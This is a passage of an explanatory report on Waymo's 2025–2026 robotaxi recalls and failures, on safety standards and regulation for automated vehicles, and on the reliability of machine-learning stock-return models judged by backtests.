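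More robotaxis could also mean more traffic. Whether this causes more crashes depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace, so Waymo uses the wrong test when it says that its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net rise. At the hub's injury rates, a Waymo mile reduces injury crashes if it replaces at least 0.18 miles of human driving. A ride that replaces a taxi easily meets this threshold, even with an empty trip to reach the passenger, but one that replaces a train journey doesn't.

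The comparison omits some harms because no vehicle touches the Waymo. The hub counts a crash if another car hits a robotaxi stopped in the road, but not if two other cars collide while avoiding it. The comparison also omits delays to emergency services. An unsigned article on The Verge Today describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Counting such events per million miles would require operators to report them, but the federal order covers only crashes.

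## Waymo's failures at school buses, floods and roadworks

Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026, mostly for behaviour that had caused no collision and so hardly affects its crash rates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes the earliest, which covered older software that let cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the latest two each appear to cover the entire driverless fleet.

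| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Newer software, released from November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Software update in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
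| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway roadworks | Software update in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips, with a final remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against a police officer's hand signal | Software update, completed on November 6 |

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive past them. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing.

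NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the older feature then made the car drive on.

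Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had a fix by November 17, after what Waymo called "successful validation". Waymo linked 12 citations but no collisions to the fault. Its safety board then looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided on a recall.

The violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

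At least one of the later cases had a different cause. Waymo employs remote agents to answer queries that its cars send in ambiguous situations. In January 2026 a car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote agent had wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. If that account is right, asking about children was also a mistake, because a driver has to stop for the bus's flashing lights whether or not any children are in sight.

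The same month, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. Head Topics reported that she had climbed out of a car in stopped traffic, that the Waymo was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and that her injuries were minor. NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28, titled *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and the NTSB is also investigating.

### The San Francisco power cut

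In December 2025 a fire cut the power to part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to Head Topics. Waymo shut down the service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm, and that the power cut had produced a backlog of these requests. It promised an update that would give the cars information about outages.

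A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 agents can answer 40 requests a minute, at 30 seconds per request. In normal traffic, 300 cars that each request help once an hour send only five requests a minute. In a power cut, each car might reach a dark signal after every minute of driving and request help each time. The agents can still answer only 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 7.5 minutes. It drives for one of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other six and a half.

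A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal this, because the car would get its answer in 30 seconds. Without another large power cut, it is hard to tell whether Waymo's update works. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that the cars also disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, though that may have been unrelated to signals.

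### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove into it. The defect was that on faster roads the software could slow for such water without stopping.

Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and using weather data to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall followed in May. NHTSA wrote in a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo still had to describe its final remedy.

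The restrictions don't seem to have been enough. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. In November, *California to Waymo* (2026), from the American truckers' magazine Land Line, listed flooding as the most recent condition that driverless cars had handled badly in California.

### Freeway roadworks

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. One car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

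One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that on a trip that month, his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it. He told his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo."

Waymo stopped freeway trips again on May 19 and filed a recall in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the cars sometimes failed to recognise roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote agents more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began returning to freeways on June 25, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July.

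Despite the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how three of them drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and went onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

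On November 6 Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. As of November 30 it was still working on a remedy.

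A crash in May led to the hand-signal recall. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, reports that a Waymo correctly stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When they had passed, the car moved off without his permission and hit another vehicle. The software hadn't kept his instruction in memory while he was out of view. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

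### New conditions, rare events and faulty rules

Freeway roadworks are the clearest case of distribution shift, because Waymo had moved its cars to a new kind of road. Around a closed freeway lane, traffic is faster, the cones are further apart, and stopping suddenly is more dangerous than on a city street. Waymo then kept changing the conditions, adding freeways in Miami in May and Austin in September. Its newer vehicles also apparently started using freeways between June and November, since the June recall covered only fifth-generation cars and the November recall also covered the sixth generation.

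But roadworks are common. Crews in large cities close freeway lanes on most nights, so anyone planning a freeway service would expect its cars to meet closures every week. The filing's second cause is an error in prioritization rather than a problem of unfamiliar data, because the car detects the cones but drives between them to avoid something else.

The weather that caused the flood was probably more common in Waymo's new Texan and Georgian markets than in Phoenix or San Francisco. The car's sensors detected the danger, but the car then followed a bad rule, which was to slow down before driving into the water. The rule may have had a reason, since most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops dead on a 40 mph road may get hit from behind. Waymo's engineers still had to decide what the car should do if the water might be too deep, and this rule was the wrong choice.

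In the school bus case, Waymo changed one part of its software, and a rule elsewhere that had caused no known trouble began to receive different predictions. Nothing outside the car had changed, so this amounts to distribution shift inside the car. Reviewing the rule by itself might not have exposed the problem, because moving out of a bus's way is usually polite. Engineers would have had to ask what happens when the rule conflicts with the duty to stop.

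A dark traffic signal is fairly ordinary, but hundreds at once are rare, and remote assistance was the weak point when it happened. The remote agents are a kind of backup, so the accident formula for run-time monitors applies to them. The backup's failure rate, b, was low on a normal day but high during the power cut, when the cars needed it most. The January school bus case shows that an agent can also be wrong with plenty of time to decide. It is therefore a little worrying that the June remedy for roadworks relied partly on giving these agents more to do.

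How often a company encounters a rare situation also depends on the size of its fleet. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so a situation that arises once in a million trips, which a human driver would probably never encounter, comes up about every two weeks.

### Why crash rates hardly register these failures

Most of these failures ended without a collision. The cars passed school buses when nobody was in their path, or drove through roadworks without hitting a worker. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour is safe. Waymo reported none in the 11 closed-lane cases of October and November, but with so few cases, the true collision rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence.

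Even a few serious injuries would hardly change Waymo's safety averages. Suppose its cars wrongly pass 100 school buses a year, and one pass in 100 seriously injures a child. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 43 serious crashes and Waymo about two. The extra crash would lower Waymo's reduction in serious crashes from about 95% to a little over 92%, yet most people would consider a fault that injures a child every year intolerable.

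Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways and delays to emergency vehicles, so it could not include the freeway incursions or the streets blocked during the power cut.

This is why the California ban can be justified even if Waymo's crash record is good. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports the ban alongside the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Land Line notes that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes reported in California in 2026 up to November 19. That count is not much use without the mileage, because Waymo runs by far the largest driverless fleet in the state.

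Regulators could count the failures directly, as illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus or entries into closed lanes per 1,000 lane closures. These rates would reveal a fault long before it showed up in injuries. Waymo's logs probably contain most of the data needed, but a car that fails to recognise a closure won't log it as one, so somebody would have to compare the cars' routes with road agencies' records.

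### Why a successful test did not mean a successful repair

Engineers usually test a fix by replaying the cases that revealed the fault. If the car now waits for the bus in all 12 cases that led to citations, they have good evidence that they fixed that fault. They have much less evidence about other causes of the same behaviour, such as a remote agent's mistake.

Most of the school bus incidents came after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced their rate, because the period after it was longer. For example, if there were 10 violations in the two months before a fix and 15 in the four months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by a quarter. But Waymo had reported that its update addressed the fault, and a modest reduction would fall well short of that.

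Waymo's record since March is better evidence. The 12 citations linked to the original fault came within about seven weeks, or roughly seven a month. At that rate, the roughly five months of school between April and early November would have produced about 36 citations. If Waymo received none, the 3/n rule puts the citation rate at no more than about a twelfth of its old level, with 95% confidence. This assumes that police and schools looked for violations as hard as before. Citations also miss some violations, including the first one Waymo found. The school bus problem may now be largely solved, but by later changes rather than the update Waymo had validated.

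A quiet period after the roadworks fix was very weak evidence that it had worked. The June filing describes incursions on three dates in the first six months of freeway service and mentions other events without describing them. Counting only those three, Waymo would have had about a 20% chance of no incursions in the 14 weeks from the cars' return on June 25 to October 1, even if the update had achieved nothing.

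It makes sense to count these failures by date instead of by car, because they come in groups. A human driver who misses a closure sign makes that mistake alone, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one misread a closure, the cars behind it were likely to misread it too. This is presumably how five entered roadworks on one day and seven on another. Engineers learn little more about how often the software misreads closures from seven cars at one closure than from one car, though seven put the road crew in more danger.

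Restricting where the cars drive only works if somebody knows where the danger is. Waymo can mark its maps with planned closures and roads that often flood, but not with a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago or a street that has never flooded before. In those places, the car still depends on the software that the restriction was meant to compensate for.

### Are the recalls working?

Waymo's defenders can point to its quick response. It restricted the cars' routes on the day of the San Antonio flood and stopped freeway trips a day after the Bay Area incursions. Because it owns every vehicle, it can update the whole fleet within weeks without relying on customers. A spokesperson said in June that the company had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and told regulators itself, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls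 robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company calling the November recalls "standard steps" as it moves into more complex conditions.

Some outside experts partly agree. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says the data still show that automated cars are safer than human drivers, though the cars often can't understand context. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomes California's ban as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". On this view, nobody can foresee every fault, and the regulators stepped in before anyone died.

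The case against Waymo is that these faults were foreseeable. Ordinary drivers encounter school buses, floods, power cuts and roadworks, and engineers could stage most of them on a closed track before the cars carry passengers. California's DMV stressed that the November incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May. Meanwhile, Waymo had extended its Californian service area in August and its freeway service in September. Koopman also points out that Waymo has a strong reason to return to freeways quickly, because it needs them to reach airports, which account for much of the value of its business. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that the California Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, want the state to revoke Waymo's licence.

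Revoking the licence seems excessive, given how few people the cars injure on city streets, but the critics have the better argument about freeways. Recalls work well when a company can show that it has fixed the fault. Waymo couldn't show that in June, yet it added another city's freeways in September based on a few weeks without incident. It could have kept trained drivers in the cars until the cars had passed several hundred closures of different kinds without an error. By the 3/n rule, 300 closures without an error would have shown with 95% confidence that the cars enter no more than one closed lane in 100.

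That is still a low standard for a fleet that encounters closures every night, and California may want a higher one. The DMV says the ban will stay until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Meanwhile, Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

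## Safety standards for automated driving

Regulators and engineers disagree about how safe a driverless car has to be, so they have no agreed figure for how much evidence California should require before it lets Waymo back onto its freeways.

### Three thresholds

The most familiar threshold is that a car should be safer than the average human driver, the comparison used on Waymo's safety hub. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers. Engineers usually aim for the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electronics and software. Under the standard, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context.

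A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that human drivers in a city average 4 injury crashes per million miles, and that drunk, speeding or distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles but have half the crashes. The other drivers then average about 2.2. A robotaxi fleet that averages 3 is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones.

Suppose an update cuts the fleet's rate to 1, lower than either group's, but the new version enters one in every 50 closed freeway lanes it encounters. Nobody has been hurt so far, only because those lanes happened to be empty. The company knows about the fault and could fix it in a month. Most safety engineers would call this risk unreasonable, since the fault could kill a road worker and is easy to fix.

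Whether the updated fleet passes the British test depends on how the government measures "careful and competent". It passes if judged by crash rate. But the Department for Transport's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes to judge behaviour against ten draft principles, the first of which is that cars should comply with temporary restrictions such as roadworks. A car that regularly drove into closed lanes would presumably fail.

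The department rejected a numerical target because small trials can't produce enough data before a vehicle is authorised, and because collision statistics arrive too late and are unreliable for some areas. These are good reasons to leave a number out of the initial decision, but weaker reasons to leave it out of the annual review that the Act requires, because a large fleet can drive enough miles within a few years to measure its injury rate, as Waymo's has.

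Judging behaviour also requires a definition of a good driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering one based on drivers who qualify for training as driving examiners, and British officials have adapted their driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. But a short driving test works for people partly because someone who understands one row of cones will understand the next. A learned model may not, so it needs to be tested on many more variations than a human candidate.

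### Finding hazards when nothing has broken

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a failed camera. Waymo's cars could enter closed lanes even when every part was working. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers such hazards, which result from what it calls functional insufficiencies. Either the specification leaves something out, or the system performs less well than the situation demands.

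The standard divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers shrink the set of known hazardous scenarios by changing the design. They shrink the unknown set by searching for its members, which then become known and can be dealt with. A closed freeway lane might go through the process like this, with invented figures:

1. **Specification.** Engineers describe the function and its operational design domain, in this case carrying passengers on freeways by day and night, including past roadworks.
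2. **Hazards.** They consider what could happen if the car entered a closed lane at 60 mph, how severe the harm could be and who could prevent it. With no driver in the car, that leaves a worker jumping clear.
3. **Acceptance criterion.** They set a limit of one entry in 10,000 closures. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes 30,000 closures without an entry.
4. **Causes.** They look for weaknesses and for conditions that trigger them. The detector may miss cones that are further apart than on city streets, or the planner may treat avoiding a nearby lorry as more important than staying out of the lane.
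5. **Changes.** They retrain the detector, correct the planner's priorities or keep the car off freeways with planned closures.
6. **Known scenarios.** They test the changed system with wide cone spacing, hidden signs and nearby lorries.
7. **Unknown scenarios.** They drive through real closures with a trained person at the wheel, and vary simulated ones at random, to find failures that nobody predicted. One might involve a police car slowing traffic where there are no cones at all.
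8. **Release.** They compare the remaining risk with the limit from step 3.
9. **Operation.** They monitor the fleet, and any entry into a closed lane sends them back to step 4.

The target in step 3 is demanding but feasible. A hundred test cars that each pass three closures a night would record 30,000 passes in 100 nights, though repeat passes of the same closure would add little evidence.

Step 7 is the hardest because the engineers don't know what they are missing. They can estimate how much they are missing from how often they still see something new. Suppose they sort 1,000 closures into types and find 40 types that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, gives a chance of about 40/1,000, or 4%, that the next closure will be of a new type. If the car enters one in ten closures of new types, those entries alone will be 40 times the number the limit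 allows. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, so it is a rough guide at best.

### Safety cases and learned components

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the whole product, including maintenance and remote assistance. Philip Koopman was its main author. The standard requires the developer to produce a safety case and provides long lists of subjects that the case must address. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving tests or a level of acceptable risk. An independent assessor has to examine the case but doesn't have to come from an outside company.

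The developer must also track measurements that could prove a claim in the safety case wrong. If a company claims that its cars enter no more than one closed lane in 10,000, it has to count both the closed lanes its cars enter and the closures they pass. Waymo's eight entries in the five weeks to November 6, 2026 would fit that claim only if its cars had passed about 80,000 closures in that time.

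ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers learned components. Under the standard, developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data, then analyse the model's errors and argue that the remaining ones are acceptable. For example, a cone detector might have to recognise a closure from 200 metres away, so its training and test images would need to include widely spaced cones on wet nights. The process closely resembles EASA's learning assurance for aircraft, and developers have the same difficulty showing that their data are representative.

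### How much of the road the tests cover

Much of the evidence for these standards comes from scenario-based testing. Engineers start with a description in words, such as "the car approaches a closed lane". They then set a range for each factor that can vary, such as speed, cone spacing, light, rain, traffic and sign position. Each test uses one value from each range.

If each of these six factors has ten possible values, there are a million combinations. A simulator can run them all, but four more factors would bring the total to 10 billion. Engineers often settle for testing every pair of values, such as heavy rain with 40-metre cone spacing. About 130 well-chosen tests can cover every pair, which lets the team report 100% pairwise coverage.

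That figure can be falsely reassuring. A car might fail only when three factors combine, such as when it is dark, the cones are far apart and a lorry hides the sign. Any three factors have 1,000 combinations of values, and 130 tests can include at most 13% of them.

Coverage also depends on the list of factors. A team that never thought of police officers slowing the traffic could cover every combination on its list and still miss that situation. Comparing the list with recordings of real driving helps, especially if the team reports what share of the recorded situations its tests represent. But many recordings will also lack rare situations.

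### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most companies. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed courses and public roads as the company's three basic types of testing. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company promised to enter new environments only when its methods supported the conclusion that its cars were ready. It also said it would monitor whether its cars kept meeting the metrics used for each approval.

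A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), sets out twelve criteria for approving a software release. They include predicted collision risk, performance in collision avoidance tests, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around vulnerable road users and how often the cars impede traffic.

These are sensible subjects, and they cover the later failures. Stopped school buses and closed lanes come under traffic rules, and the San Francisco power cut comes under impeding traffic. So the failures probably happened because the tests were too narrow or the pass marks were too low. Outsiders can't tell which, because Waymo hasn't published the pass marks.

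### The law in late 2026

The main systems differ most in who has to be convinced before a car carries passengers:

| | Threshold | Who checks the evidence first | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | A national approval authority | A change to the approved system, which the manufacturer must report |
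| European Union | The safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios and hazards | A national approval authority | The same, while member states control where services run |
| Great Britain (planned) | Careful and competent | The approval authority, then the Secretary of State for Transport | Details not settled, but cars must stay within the limits of their authorisation |
| US federal rules | No standard yet for how the software drives | The manufacturer | Nothing automatic, though NHTSA can investigate |
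| California | A safety case and a minimum test mileage | The Department of Motor Vehicles | Expansion beyond the permit's conditions, or action by the department |

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on fully autonomous driving on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first global ones of their kind. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. That is later than the estimate of about a month given in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

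The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, explains that manufacturers need a safety case, regular audits, a data recorder and an incident reporting system. Authorities can demand further tests, but the draft sets no numerical performance limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

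One clause in the draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no developer can guarantee. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that rules that treat safety as absolute create legal uncertainty for developers, who have to balance safety against mobility. The authorities will have to read the clause together with the unreasonable-risk test. The official guidance on interpretation was still in draft in September. A European Commission paper from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists the suitability of safety cases among matters needing more work.

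The European Union (EU) has had its own approval rules for automated driving since 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover safety management, traffic scenarios, the assessment of simulation results and the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use. The European Commission (2025) explains that UN regulations can enter EU law as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules.

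In Great Britain, a vehicle will need technical approval and then authorisation to drive itself, and a regulator will monitor it in use. The consultation on the safety principles closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027. The tenth draft principle requires comparisons with human drivers to come from similar places and to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, which is relevant to any company using American data.

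The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, withdrew a proposed voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles on June 26 and proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual controls, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA is now working on "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and aims to finish this work before President Trump's term ends.

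Fixed tests would give manufacturers that certainty, but manufacturers could tune their software to pass them. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing the ranges of test values for each scenario but keeping the exact values secret.

Two bills in Congress would require safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act would make manufacturers of automated vehicles show their safety cases to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), though Smart Cities Dive reports that manufacturers could certify the cases themselves. The BUILD America 250 Act applies to driverless trucks, and its safety cases would have to cover how the trucks recognize school buses and emergency vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. A House committee voted 62 to 2 in May to advance that bill.

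California's new rules for autonomous vehicles date from April 28, 2026. A company must test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case. Police can now report a car's traffic violations to its manufacturer, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, its speed, or the places and weather in which it drives. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

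The mileage requirement is a very weak test by itself. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only, with 95% confidence, that the injury-crash rate is at most 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark on Waymo's hub. Nearly all the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

Software updates are difficult for every regulatory system to handle. Under type approval, Waymo would probably have had to report the August 2025 release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses, but the authority would have depended largely on Waymo's account of what the release affected. Federal law in the United States required no approval. An authority can't repeat a full assessment for every release, so it needs to audit how the company tests its updates and check a sample of them itself.

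### Koopman's objections and the developers' replies

Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety requires more than a lower net risk than a human driver's. They also consider negligence, fairness and the transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis covering the same miles injure 30 of each. Total injuries fall by 40%, but injuries to pedestrians rise by half. Under the sixth British principle, cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group.

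Negligence matters because an injured person's claim concerns a single crash. A court wouldn't excuse a human driver who ran a red light and hit somebody just because the driver had gone 20 years without an accident. Koopman and Widen would hold an automated driver to legal and ethical limits as well as to an average safety record. They also argue that existing standards concentrate on identified hazards and carry over assumptions from vehicles with a human in charge.

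Developers reply that a standard has to be measurable. Companies told the British government that nobody had defined a level above "careful and competent", and that a stricter rule would differ from the international one. Other respondents warned that a stricter rule would delay deployment, and one suggested that very cautious cars might provoke people into driving more aggressively.

The argument about delay has some merit. At the crash rates on Waymo's hub, human drivers would have about 620 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over the 200 million miles those cars now cover in a year. But the hub's comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't justify sending the cars back into freeway roadworks. Koopman's approach also doesn't require stopping the whole service. A regulator can let the cars keep driving on city streets, where their record is good, and keep them off freeways until they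 reliably stay out of closed lanes, as California is currently doing.

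## Trading models that fit the past and fail later

A regulator can keep robotaxis on streets where their record is good, but a trading firm has to use its model in future markets when the model's record always comes from past ones. Most of the evidence for a new model comes from backtests, or trials of a strategy on past market data.

### Predicting returns from a weak signal

A typical machine-learning model for shares predicts each share's return over the next month from facts known at the end of the current month, such as the company's size, profits and recent price changes. A long-short portfolio buys the shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short those with the lowest, meaning it borrows and sells them, and profits if their prices fall. When the whole market moves, gains on one side offset losses on the other, so the portfolio's return depends mainly on how well the model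 ranks the shares.

The signal is weak because next month's price depends mostly on news that hasn't happened yet. A model can locate a runway from a photograph, but it can learn little about next month's surprises from a company's accounts. Other investors have already read those accounts and traded on them.

The best-known study is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* by Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020). It used monthly returns for nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016. The models received about 900 inputs: 94 characteristics of each company, the same characteristics multiplied by each of eight measures of the economy, and the company's industry. They compared linear models, decision trees and neural networks with one to five hidden layers, and tested them on data from 1987 to 2016.

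They measured fit with R², the share of the variation in returns that the predictions explain, compared with always predicting zero. Ordinary regression on all the inputs scored about −3.5%, so it did worse than predicting zero. The best network scored 0.40%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between predictions and returns. If both followed bell curves, the model would get the direction right about 52% of the time.

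Such a small advantage can still be valuable if a firm spreads it over many shares. The usual measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk. It is the average return above that of a safe asset such as cash, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A portfolio that beats cash by 6% a year with a standard deviation of 12% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.06, repeated bets on one share would have a ratio of about 0.2 a year. A hundred independent bets would raise it tenfold, to about 2.2, but if the hundred bets moved together enough to behave like ten independent ones, the ratio would be only 0.7.

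Gu, Kelly and Xiu reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.77 for an investor who used a network's forecasts to decide how much to hold of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Holding the index throughout gave 0.51. Their best long-short portfolio reached 1.35 when larger companies had more weight and 2.45 when every company had the same weight.

### Small companies, trading costs and a new test

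The gap between 1.35 and 2.45 suggests that much of the profit came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade and often hard to borrow. *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, 2023) found that profits from deep-learning signals shrank considerably without the smallest companies or without financially distressed ones, and shrank further after reasonable trading costs.

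Suppose a firm's long-short portfolio earns 1% a month before costs, and the firm replaces 60% of the shares on each side every month. Each replacement takes two trades, so the firm trades 2.4 times its capital each month. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, as it might for shares in large companies, the firm pays 0.24% a month and keeps most of the profit. At 0.5%, it pays 1.2% a month and loses money.

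*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) repeated the study with data up to 2021. The paper's long-short rule smoothed the boundary between the shares it bought and those it left out. The S&P 500 portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.61 over the same period.

| Model | R² | Sharpe ratio, timing the S&P 500 | Sharpe ratio, long-short | Long-short significantly better than the S&P 500? |
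|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (linear) | 0.30% | 0.53 | 1.69 | Yes |
| Partial least squares (linear) | 0.24% | 0.47 | 1.88 | Yes |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 0.33% | 0.61 | 2.20 | Yes |
| Network, 2 layers | 0.12% | 0.49 | 1.47 | Yes |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.16% | 0.59 | 0.95 | No |
| Network, 4 layers | 0.07% | 0.51 | 0.11 | No |
| Network, 5 layers | 0.08% | 0.52 | −0.01 | No |

None of the timing strategies significantly beat holding an index, so the earlier result for timing looks fragile. The long-short result is stronger, because the one-layer network beat the S&P 500 by more than five standard errors, which is too much to be luck among a handful of models.

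The failure of the deeper networks is more worrying for a firm that wants to use one. The four-layer network had produced the best long-short portfolios in the original study. The new study shares 360 of its 420 test months with the original, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the methods. Barendse and Cheng had replaced the penalty that discourages large parameters, averaged three networks and changed the portfolio rule. A firm could easily have made the same choices and ended up with a worthless strategy.

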